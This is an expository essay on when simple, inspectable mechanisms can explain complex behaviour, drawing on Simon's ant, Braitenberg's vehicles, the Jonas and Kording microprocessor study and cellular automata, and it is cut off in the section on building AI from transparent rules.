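# Transparent Mechanisms and Learned Models: When Can Complex Behaviour Be Explained?

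## What a mechanism must do to explain behaviour

A mechanism is a set of parts whose interactions produce a behaviour. A clock's spring and gears, for example, move its hands, and someone who has seen how they fit together can say why the hands move and what will happen if a gear loses a tooth. Developers can read every number inside a large neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots, but nobody can explain most of what it does in this way. Some researchers conclude that, if people are to trust AI, engineers should build it from simple mechanisms that anyone can inspect. Whether this would work depends on how much complex behaviour a simple mechanism can produce, and on what a mechanism must do to count as an explanation.

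Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued that complex behaviour need not have a complex cause. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and a friend who saw only the sketch might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon wrote that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that most of the apparent complexity of its behaviour reflects its surroundings.

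Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis. To test it, we assume the ant follows a few simple rules (take steep slopes at an angle, go around what it cannot cross) and check whether they account for its behaviour on this beach and on similar ones. The test includes similar beaches because a list of every turn the ant took would reproduce one walk perfectly but would not predict the next.

### White boxes, black boxes and two kinds of opacity

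If Simon was right, the ant's rules form a white-box model, one whose parts and rules a person can read and follow from input to output. People judge a black-box model only by its inputs and outputs, because its inner workings are hidden or too complicated to follow.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, used both terms for electrical circuits, in a preface that he added to the book in 1961. Wiener's black box performs a definite operation on the voltage that enters it, but the engineer may know nothing of the structure inside. A white box is a circuit that the engineer has built to a known plan, to secure a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener used white boxes to analyse black ones. The engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a set of white boxes, each of which computes one standard term of a mathematical series. If B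 is the black box's output and W₁, W₂ and so on are the outputs of the white boxes, the engineer multiplies B by each W from moment to moment and averages the product over time. With suitably chosen white boxes, that average is the coefficient c of the white box in question, and the sum

c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + c₃W₃ + …

comes to behave like the black box. Its internal structure, Wiener noted, may still be "vastly different". A readable model can therefore match what a system does and be wrong about how the system does it. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model really computes, and agreement between outputs does not establish that.

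The meanings of "white box" and "black box" have since changed. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025) report in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* that engineers traditionally classified models by the source of their knowledge, calling those built from physical laws white boxes and those fitted to data black boxes. With the spread of machine learning, readability has become the deciding criterion. The two criteria can classify the same model differently. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to read even though it comes from data. A detailed physical simulation based on known laws can be too intricate for anyone to follow.

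Opacity also has two sources. The workings may be secret, in which case the owner can end the opacity by publishing them, or they may be too complicated to follow even when published. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for certifying machine-learning products from the Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA and the University of Linz, describes both. Customers of a machine-learning service usually face a black box because the provider restricts access. Winter and colleagues nevertheless call learned models white boxes, because the developers can trace and reproduce every operation. They also grant that there can be too many operations for a person to understand the process as a whole, and that reproducing a calculation does not amount to interpreting it. By the definition given above, a network that its developers can trace but not follow is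 therefore a black box, even if nothing about it is secret.

### The four requirements

To explain a behaviour, a mechanism should be inspectable, sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, compact, and usable by a person to predict new cases. Each requirement rules out some mechanisms that meet the other three.

To explain behaviour, a mechanism must be open to inspection, with definite parts and rules that are neither secret nor vague. It must also be sufficient, meaning that running it produces the behaviour. "The ant is trying to get home" is true and short, but nobody could draw the ant's path from it without adding the rules about slopes and obstacles.

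The case for compactness is clearest in games. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules can never lose. A table listing the right move for every position would be just as open to inspection and just as unbeatable, but its reader would learn much less about the game. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried to write one in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording hold that compactness has so far been necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests this is because good explanations compress what people observe by exploiting regularities in it. Compactness comes in degrees, and these arguments don't settle how short an explanation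 must be.

Of the requirements, researchers can most directly test whether a person can predict what the model will do. They give people the model and an input, and ask for the output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a multiple-choice survey to ask people what a formula would yield and how it would behave as one variable changed. The paper notes that no standard protocol exists; an earlier study had instead measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's true output. Even a compact model can fail such a test. Cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one short rule, are white-box models, but people may still be unable to predict their later states.

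These requirements overlap with three senses of transparency that many researchers use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separated them after arguing that "interpretable" had no agreed meaning. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, but in 2016 they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

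A model is simulatable if it is compact and a person can work out its predictions by hand. Lipton noticed that size here can mean the size of the whole model or the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but any one case passes through only a few of them, so a person could work out each prediction quickly without understanding the whole tree. Decomposability requires more than inspection, because a person may read a number without knowing what it stands for. Even a number with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

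Sufficiency has no counterpart in Lipton's scheme because Lipton was asking about the model itself, which always reproduces its own behaviour. Sufficiency matters when someone offers a smaller mechanism to explain a larger system. Algorithmic transparency matches none of the four requirements, since it describes how a model came about. Later writers have used the term more loosely. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it covers any model whose procedure from input to output is clear, such as one that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested, so that every simulatable model also has the other two properties. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can do the calculations for a tiny network by hand without knowing what its inputs mean or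 whether training would find the same solution again.

Lipton points out that no type of model is inherently readable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. Researchers who want readable trees therefore have to keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of the standard decision trees in its model comparison to keep them readable.

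### Bonini's paradox

Rule lists become unreadable as they grow, and they usually grow because someone wants them to fit the world better. In the early 1960s Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote a computer simulation of a business firm that decided how much to produce and what prices to charge. He could simulate many years of decisions quickly and vary both the firm's procedures and its market. Although Bonini had written every rule in the program himself, he admitted in his dissertation that the model was too complex for anyone to trace a pattern of behaviour through the firm: "we cannot pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism in the model."

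In *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, Starbuck (2004), a fellow student, states the general lesson as Bonini's paradox. As a model becomes more realistic, it becomes as hard to understand as the process it represents. A record of the program's steps helps less than one might expect, because a simulation takes so many small steps that the record is itself hard to understand. The standing objection to building capable AI from readable parts is therefore that the whole may not be readable even if the parts are.

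The usual reply is that a model need not be complete. *Philosophy of Modeling* (Podnieks, 2018) traces this idea to a 1945 paper by Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which described abstraction as replacing a part of the world with a model of "similar but simpler structure". The AI researcher Marvin Minsky made the idea more exact in 1965, saying that one thing is a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer the questions that interest them. A model can then leave out whatever makes no difference to those answers. Simon relied on the same idea when he suggested that an ant's complexity at the level of cells and molecules may be largely irrelevant to how it gets round a pebble.

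Whether an explanation can leave out detail depends on the system. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording explain that this works because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting their behaviour. In a brain, each cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth, so the omitted detail may be what produces the behaviour. The way to find out whether a detail matters is to remove it in an experiment and see what changes.

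### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a further number called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. This produces one number, the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters.

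Take a neuron with two inputs, 3 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1. Its total is

(3 × 0.5) + (2 × −1) + 1 = 0.5.

A common rule is to keep a positive total and turn a negative one into zero, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the total falls to −1.5 and the activation is 0. Anyone can check this and see that the first input raises the activation and the second lowers it twice as strongly. The neuron meets all four requirements.

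Training is almost as easy to follow at this scale. Suppose the right answer for the inputs 3 and 2 is 1. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the right answer, and a simple version squares the gap, which here gives (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Calculus gives the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the loss. One small step in that direction changes the weights to 0.53 and −0.98 and the bias to 1.01. The neuron now outputs 0.64, and the loss falls to about 0.13. Training a network means repeating such steps over many examples, adjusting all the parameters at once.

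Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and in the simplest networks each neuron takes its inputs from the layer before. Winter and colleagues describe how such a network typically learns to classify photographs, which it receives as lists of pixel values. Through training, without a programmer specifying what to detect, neurons in the first layer come to respond to edges and corners, and neurons in later layers to things like a dog's eye or the wheel of a car.

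Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all the large ones use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which work on each position separately. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token.

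All of this is arithmetic of the kind shown above, but it is hard to follow because there is so much of it. A language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. A person doing one multiplication every second, without stopping, would need about 32 years to produce a single token. The finished worksheet would be open to inspection and would reproduce the model's output exactly, but it would be as long as the calculation it was meant to explain. To find out what the model would have done with a slightly different sentence, the person would have to start again. The intermediate numbers are also unlabelled, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This is possibly because networks represent more features (patterns of activity that stand for something a person can name) than they have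 neurons, so the features overlap. This hypothesis is known as superposition.

Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect no short version of the worksheet. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and most of the information in them comes from the world. That information includes particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. No rule generates these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were not readable.

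Simon ran into the same difficulty when he moved from ants to people. To keep the claim that a thinking person is simple, he proposed counting the contents of memory as part of the environment. A similar move would make neural networks simple by treating the design and training procedure as the ant and the weights as the beach. But someone who asks why a network gave a particular answer is asking about the weights, so for that question the weights are part of the mechanism.

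However, the argument from stored facts applies to a network as a whole. A single behaviour, such as adding two numbers, might depend on a small part of the network that a person could describe briefly, even if a description of everything stored in the network would be extremely long. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allowed that someone might one day find a compact language for describing trained networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such descriptions by trying to work out the computations inside a trained network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that an explanation in this field concern the network itself, follow the causal process from end to end, and be open to refutation.

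## Braitenberg's vehicles and the microprocessor test

In *Vehicles* (1984), a short book of thought experiments, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described fourteen kinds of small machine and considered how each would look to somebody who had never seen its wiring. He started with the mechanism, whereas researchers who take a trained network apart start with a finished system and look for the mechanism inside it. He expected onlookers to describe the machines in psychological terms almost at once, even though "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put there ourselves" (quoted in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4*, 2007).

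### Two sensors and two motors

Vehicle 1 has one sensor and one motor, and the more the sensor picks up, the faster the motor runs. With a temperature sensor, it moves quickly through warm places and slowly through cold ones, so it seems to like the cold, as notes on the book from Sarah Lawrence College point out. Vehicle 2 has a sensor and a motor on each side. Each sensor controls one motor, whose speed rises with the sensor's reading. The builder can connect each sensor to the motor on its own side with straight wires, or to the motor on the other side with crossed wires.

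Suppose the sensors respond to light, the motors drive a left and a right wheel, and each wheel's speed equals the reading that reaches it. A lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor 0.4. With straight wires, the left wheel runs at 0.8 and the right wheel at 0.4. The left wheel travels farther, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. With crossed wires, the speeds are swapped and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp.

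Each vehicle's movement changes the light that reaches its sensors, and so changes their readings. If the readings stayed the same, the vehicle would drive in a circle. Instead, the straight-wired vehicle leaves the bright area and slows down as its readings fall. The crossed one turns until the lamp is straight ahead, and then both readings rise as it gets nearer, so it hits the lamp at high speed.

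Braitenberg called the straight-wired vehicle (2a) a coward and the crossed one (2b) aggressive, in passages that teaching notes from the University of Sussex quote. Observers use these words because 2a rushes away from a light and slows down at a distance, like a frightened animal, while 2b charges at it like an angry one. The words have some predictive value, since anyone who thinks of 2a as a coward will correctly expect it to leave a lit corner. But they are misleading about the cause. Neither vehicle has a part that registers danger, and they behave differently only because the two wires are crossed in 2b and straight in 2a.

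In Vehicle 3 the wires inhibit the motors, so that a stronger reading makes a wheel turn more slowly. One pair of equations covers both vehicles. It comes from Gallio Lab's *Braitenberg Vehicle Evolution*, a simulation of a fly avoiding heat, and is simplified here by using the raw sensor readings:

v_L = a·s_L + b·s_R + v₀

v_R = a·s_R + b·s_L + v₀

Here s_L and s_R are the left and right sensor readings, v_L and v_R are the wheel speeds, a is the strength of the straight wires, b is the strength of the crossed wires, and v₀ is the speed in the dark. Let an exciting wire have strength 1, an inhibiting wire −1 and a missing wire 0, and let v₀ be 0 for Vehicle 2 and 1 for Vehicle 3. The same lamp then gives these results:

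| Vehicle | Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Straight, exciting | 0.8 | 0.4 | Away from the lamp | Coward |
| 2b | Crossed, exciting | 0.4 | 0.8 | Towards the lamp | Aggressive |
| 3a | Straight, inhibiting | 0.2 | 0.6 | Towards the lamp | Loves the source |
| 3b | Crossed, inhibiting | 0.6 | 0.2 | Away from the lamp | Explorer |

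Subtracting one equation from the other gives the difference in speed that makes a vehicle turn:

v_R − v_L = (b − a)(s_L − s_R)

A vehicle therefore turns towards the brighter side whenever b is greater than a. The difference b − a is 1 for both the aggressive vehicle 2b (1 − 0) and the loving vehicle 3a (0 − (−1)). Given the same readings, they steer towards the lamp at the same rate, so an observer who noted only the turning could not tell them apart. Their speeds differ, though. Vehicle 3a slows down as the light grows stronger and comes to rest facing the lamp.

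In Vehicle 4, a stronger reading speeds up the motor until the reading reaches a certain level, then slows it down. For example, a crossed vehicle might have a wheel speed that equals the reading up to 0.6 and then falls as fast as it rose, so that a reading of 0.8 gives a speed of 0.4. If the lamp is far away on its left, with readings of 0.5 on the left and 0.3 on the right, the vehicle turns towards the light. Closer in, at 0.8 and 0.4, both wheels run at 0.4 and it goes straight. Nearer still, at 1.0 and 0.6, the right wheel runs at 0.2 and the left at 0.6, and it turns away. Such a vehicle can approach, veer off, circle back and veer off again. According to the Sussex notes, with responses like these you have to run the vehicle to find out what it will do.

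### Grey Walter's tortoises

Braitenberg's machines were imaginary, but the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter had built similar ones in 1948. Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson (2010), in *From Bricks to Brains*, describe his two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which he made from wartime surplus and parts of old clocks and gas meters. Each had a photocell, a touch contact under its shell, two miniature radio valves and two motors, one for driving and one for steering.

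In the dark, the drive motor pushed the tortoise forward while the steering motor slowly turned the front wheel, so it wandered in loops. Moderate light stopped the steering motor, and the tortoise headed for the light. Very bright light restarted the steering motor at twice the speed, and the tortoise veered off. When something knocked the shell, the photocell stopped affecting the motors, and the tortoise alternated between driving fast with slow turns and driving slowly with fast turns until it got free.

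Grey Walter fixed candles to the tortoises' shells and took long-exposure photographs, which showed paths as tangled as that of Simon's ant. Between two lamps, a tortoise approached one, turned away when the light grew too strong, and then went to the other. Each tortoise also had a small lamp that lit only while it was steering. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection and the steering stopped, which turned the lamp off. Without the reflection, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. The tortoise flickered and jigged "like a clumsy Narcissus", and Grey Walter presented this as self-recognition. The lamp and the steering circuit explain the behaviour without any representation of a self.

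The tortoises were supposed to return to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Dawson and colleagues, drawing on research by the roboticist Owen Holland, report that this rarely worked well. They also report that after the first hutch burned down, its replacement had a lamp but no charger.

### Uphill analysis, downhill invention

Braitenberg called the general lesson of his vehicles the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is easy to invent a small machine that behaves in interesting ways, but much harder to work out from behaviour alone what is inside a machine someone else built. He gave two reasons in a passage that Swarthmore College quotes. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can be sure which one is present without looking inside. People who analyse a mechanism also tend to overestimate its complexity.

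Different mechanisms can behave identically. For example, a single wire of strength 1 could be replaced with two wires side by side, one of strength 2 and one of strength −1. For any reading s, the wheel still receives 2s − s = s, so watching the vehicle would not reveal the change under any lighting. Researchers who study language models have a related problem, because several circuits can fit the same network. Observation can still rule out many mechanisms, but it can't narrow the list to one.

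Whether people overestimate complexity is a psychological question. A Swarthmore College exercise had each student show three people a group of light-seeking robots for at least five minutes and note whether the viewers imagined more elaborate controls than the robots had. With only three viewers per student, this was more a classroom demonstration than an experiment.

Research on crickets provides better evidence. Biologists had thought that a cricket walking towards a song first analyses the song and then locates it. Dawson and colleagues describe a robot, built by Barbara Webb and a colleague, with only four model neurons, two for hearing and two for turning. It was designed to locate sounds, yet it performed worse when its builders altered the gaps between syllables, meandered when the song came from overhead, and chose one song when several were playing. Biologists had usually taken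 such meandering in live crickets as evidence of song analysis. The robot's selectivity came from the distance between its ears and the delays in its neurons. Real crickets may still analyse songs, but much of the evidence that they do also fits a simpler mechanism.

Dawson and colleagues found a similar gap between behaviour and mechanism when they built Vehicle 2 from LEGO and attached a pen. The vehicle drew a complicated line as it followed a moving light. A program that reproduced the drawing as a list of commands (forward, turn, pen down) would be long and would leave out the light.

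The downhill half of the law, which says that invention is easy, is weaker than it sounds. One of Dawson's students built two of these vehicles and put a lamp on the back of one, hoping the other would follow it in convoy. It never did, even after she made brighter lamps with their own battery packs. Other observers saw the robots interact in complicated ways she had not planned. Invention is easy if any behaviour will do, but an engineer who needs a particular behaviour may know how every wire is connected and still not get it. This matters for any proposal to make AI trustworthy by building it from simple parts.

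### Vehicles that nobody designed

In the later chapters of *Vehicles*, the maker also stops designing the wiring. According to Shalizi's review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, the maker instead picks up vehicles and copies them carelessly, making mistakes. Vehicles that destroy themselves or leave the laboratory can no longer be copied.

The maker can follow this procedure without knowing why a vehicle survived. Most copying mistakes will do harm, but a few will help, and the maker will reproduce those as readily as the original wiring. After enough rounds, the laboratory will contain working vehicles that nobody designed. To explain one, the maker would have to do the uphill work of analysis, watching it and tracing its wires as a biologist would with an animal, despite having built it.

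Braitenberg also imagined vehicles that learn. They contain a wire called mnemotrix, which conducts better the more often the two parts it connects are active together. Another wire, ergotrix, conducts in one direction and strengthens when one part is active just after the other. With these wires, a vehicle forms associations between things that occur together and expectations about what comes next. Its maker knows the rule for how the wires change, but each wire's strength depends on what the vehicle has encountered, so two vehicles built to the same plan will become different. Braitenberg also added a control that makes every part harder to excite when overall activity rises, which stops associations from spreading without limit. Shalizi points out that this control can make the vehicle's behaviour chaotic, in the technical sense, and so impossible to predict far ahead.

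These are still thought experiments, and the later ones leave out much of the engineering. Machines produced by selection can also sometimes be explained. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) reports on robot controllers that researchers evolved to reach a light. The best controller used a different strategy from the crossed wires of Vehicle 2b. The robot drove backwards when it saw no light and forwards when it did, until the light passed out of view. From some starting positions, the left sensor played no part in the approach. Nobody had designed this strategy, but the researchers could state it in two short sentences after plotting the robot's paths to twelve different lights. Their summary describes the robot's behaviour without explaining how the controller produces it, and they warned that the two phases they described in its movements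 did not imply two sets of rules inside the controller.

The wiring alone is not enough to predict what even the simplest vehicles will do. Brown University's *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, course notes for robot builders, points out that someone with the full wiring diagram may still struggle to explain how it leads to the observed behaviour. According to Rañó's *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3*, the vehicles had no formal theory for years, and roboticists used them mainly for teaching. Rañó modelled Vehicles 2 and 3 as non-linear dynamical systems, which are sets of equations for how a system changes from moment to moment, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes.

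Two vehicles that respond to each other are harder still. When one moves, the other's sensor readings change, so it moves too, which changes the first one's readings. In *The Open Dynamics of Braitenberg Vehicles*, a book that took ten years to produce, Hotton and Yoshimi (2024) analysed such pairs mathematically and found that they can meander, spiral, wind around and follow each other. One chapter deals with relative equilibria, motions in which the vehicles keep the same arrangement relative to each other while the pair moves as a whole, for instance by revolving about a common point. Braitenberg introduced his vehicles in 32 pages. Yoshimi says in UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024) that the book confirms and expands Braitenberg's ideas, and sets out all the possible patterns in rigorous detail over 250 pages.

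The mechanism of a pair of vehicles is open to inspection, sufficient to produce the pair's behaviour, and about as compact as a mechanism can be. Anyone can work out by hand what the pair will do in the next moment, but it took a book-length analysis by a mathematician and a philosopher to work out what it will do in the long run. Predictability therefore depends on how far ahead one wants to look and how much mathematics one can use.

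### A chip with every transistor known

Braitenberg's point about identical behaviour applies only when we can't see inside the vehicle. Opening it would show its wiring, and many neuroscientists hope that complete recordings and wiring diagrams will reveal the brain's mechanisms in the same way. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether such data would be enough to understand a system. They chose a microprocessor that engineers already understood, gave themselves complete access to it, and analysed it with standard neuroscience methods.

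The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, with a near-identical version in the Atari Video Game System. An earlier team had removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 active transistors, which act as electrical switches, are connected. They then built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The games ran without a player because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls.

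They could say in advance what a good explanation would look like, since engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction switches on other units, such as a circuit that adds the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip), and the processor then moves to the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Someone who knows this can explain the chip at whichever level a question requires.

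The first analysis used only the wiring diagram. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their connections, as neuroscientists sort cells. It found some real patterns, including a group that stores information and others that mostly invert signals. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal what the circuits compute.

Jonas and Kording next tried ablation, which means disabling part of a system to see what changes. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Of the rest, about 200 stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one.

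If this were a brain, a researcher might think those 186 transistors were responsible for a particular behaviour and start talking about *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording knew that no such thing exists. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may need an operation to start that the others do not. The measurements correctly show that a certain game cannot start without a certain transistor, but they don't show what the transistor does. In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik had mocked the same reasoning by imagining colleagues who try to understand radios by shooting metal particles at them and noting which damaged parts cause which faults.

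Ablation works well on Vehicle 2b. Cutting the wire from its left sensor stops the right wheel while the left keeps turning, so the vehicle circles to the right. This shows fairly directly what the wire does, because it has only one function and the behaviour depends on only two wires. But on the chip, a single transistor may take part in many operations, and each game uses many operations at once.

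Recording activity was no more successful. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a neuron firing, and looked for transistors whose firing rate depended on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few showed a strong relation, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly connected with pixel brightness. The relation probably arose because the game passes through different stages, which affect both the screen and the transistors. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like those in brain recordings. Researchers often take such rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute and communicate, but in the chip they were by-products of the computation.

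A model that assumed the transistors act independently failed badly at predicting how many in a group of 64 would fire together. Yet pairs of transistors showed little correlation, which would normally suggest independence.

Two further methods came closer. Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The other method compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording recognised the matches because they already had a list of 25 known signals to compare the patterns with. Even then, someone who knows that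 a chip has a clock and reads from memory understands very little about how it processes information.

The simulator shows that a mechanism can be completely open to inspection and reproduce the games without being an explanation. Its list of several thousand transistors and their connections is not compact, and nobody could use it to predict a game without running the simulation. The methods also failed to recover the textbook account of the chip, which is compact and lets a student work out what the processor will do with a given instruction.

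One objection is that a brain is not a microprocessor, so methods that fail on one may still succeed on the other. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be wary of generalising, since brains evolved and the 6502 was designed by a small team. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of component instead of hundreds, nothing in it happens at random, and the researchers could change any part of it.

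The more serious objection is that Jonas and Kording asked poor questions. A video game is a bad probe because it mixes many operations. If the chip had run a program that only added numbers, ablation might well have picked out the adder. They make this criticism themselves, and suggest that researchers could look for adders if they suspected the chip contained them, use better methods to search for a hierarchy of parts, or compare several processors. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches then in use. So the study supports the uphill half of Braitenberg's law in a limited form: recording everything inside a system does not by itself produce an explanation, and the analyst also needs a good guess about what to look for.

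Researchers can make such guesses about a designed chip because people built it from adders and registers and named those parts. Trained neural networks have no comparable list of named parts. Jonas and Kording noted that researchers had made some progress in explaining networks that classify images, but that more complex networks remained opaque. Kording and Lillicrap later argued that a trained network as a whole may have no short description, in which case better experiments would explain at most particular things it does.

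"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" recommends testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. A method that yields a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" has failed. This is obvious on the 6502, but the same result in a brain or a large network might be mistaken for a discovery.

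## Cellular automata: known rules, unpredictable results

Jonas and Kording had to work out what the parts of a chip were for, but a cellular automaton's whole mechanism fits into a few lines that anyone can read before running it. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann devised cellular automata in the 1940s as a possible way to simulate self-reproduction. Since then, some researchers have cited them as a model example of a transparent machine, and others as proof that a transparent machine can still be unpredictable.

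### The Game of Life by hand

A cellular automaton has five parts: a lattice of cells, a set of possible states, a starting pattern, a neighbourhood and an update rule. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, the lattice is a grid of squares, and each cell is either alive or dead. The player chooses the starting pattern. A cell's neighbourhood is the cell itself and the eight cells around it. The update rule applies to every cell at once and uses the number of live cells among those eight. If exactly two are alive, the cell keeps its state; if exactly three are alive, it is alive at the next step; otherwise, it is dead.

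A horizontal row of three live cells becomes a column after one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and stays alive. Each end cell has only one and dies. The cells just above and below the middle one have three each and come alive. The next step turns the column back into a row, so the pattern is horizontal after every even number of steps, and anyone can predict that it will be horizontal after a million.

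Longer rows behave quite differently:

| Live cells in the row | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 | Flips between a row and a column for ever |
| 4 | Becomes a ring of six cells after 2 steps, then never changes |
| 5 | Becomes four separate lines of three after 6 steps, which flip for ever |
| 6 | Dies out completely at step 12 |

A patient reader can check each of these on squared paper, but nobody could tell from the rule alone that a sixth cell would kill the pattern. The only obvious way to find out is to work through all twelve steps.

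### A white-box model of grass

V. L. and L. V. Kalmykov, two biophysicists in Pushchino, Russia, have made the most ambitious case for building science and AI from such rules. They started from an existing Game of Life program and replaced its rules with ecological ones. *A white-box model of population growth* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2015) describes the simplest version, which imitates lawn grasses that spread by underground shoots.

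Each site on the lattice holds at most one plant. A site is free, occupied or regenerating, and a fourth state marks the border. A plant lives for one step, and its site then spends one step regenerating while the resources recover. A site that is free or has just regenerated becomes occupied if at least one neighbour is occupied. Otherwise, it is free.

Suppose each site has six neighbours, a plant can spread to all of them, and one plant starts in the middle of a large empty lattice. After one step there are six plants in a ring around a regenerating centre. After two steps there are 13, because the next ring has 12 sites and the centre has been resettled. The next two steps bring the population to 24 and then 37. The population grows by more at each step as long as the wave of plants has empty ground ahead. On a finite lattice the wave runs out of empty ground, so growth slows and the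 population curve levels off in an S shape.

The curve is a double S if a plant can spread to only three of its six neighbouring sites and the edges of the lattice join up so that there is no border. Growth slows, picks up again and slows a second time. Kalmykov and Kalmykov ran lattices from 3 × 3 to 98 × 98 sites and varied the position of the first plant. Its position affected the curve only when the lattice had a border.

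Ecologists usually draw the single S-shaped curve with an equation that the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, r its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K the largest population that the habitat can support. The equation is as easy to read as Kalmykov and Kalmykov's rules, but they call it a black-box model because it contains no individuals and does not show how they affect each other. Their automaton adds a mechanism at the level of single plants. However, the S-shaped curve is weak evidence that real grass follows this mechanism, because almost anything that multiplies in a limited space will produce one, as the equation itself does.

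The model is more informative about competition. According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resources cannot coexist indefinitely, because one will displace the other. *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2024) summarises a series of automata in which every individual of every species consumes the same amount of the same resources. In some conditions where ecologists had thought coexistence impossible, these complete competitors coexisted for as long as the model ran. In another version, the population suddenly died out when resources took longer to recover.

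Transparency is a real advantage here because a sceptic can check the counterexample site by site, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a principle meant to hold in every case. The paper also claims to have solved the paradox of biodiversity, the puzzle of why so many similar species survive side by side. That would require showing that real meadows stay diverse for the same reason, which a model of identical, immobile plants cannot do by itself.

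### From ecology to AI

Kalmykov and Kalmykov then propose to build AI in the same way. They regard attempts to explain neural networks after training as a dead end, and instead want to pair each network with a transparent form of symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols with fixed meanings. They say four obstacles have held symbolic AI back for half a century, and that cellular automata can overcome all of them.

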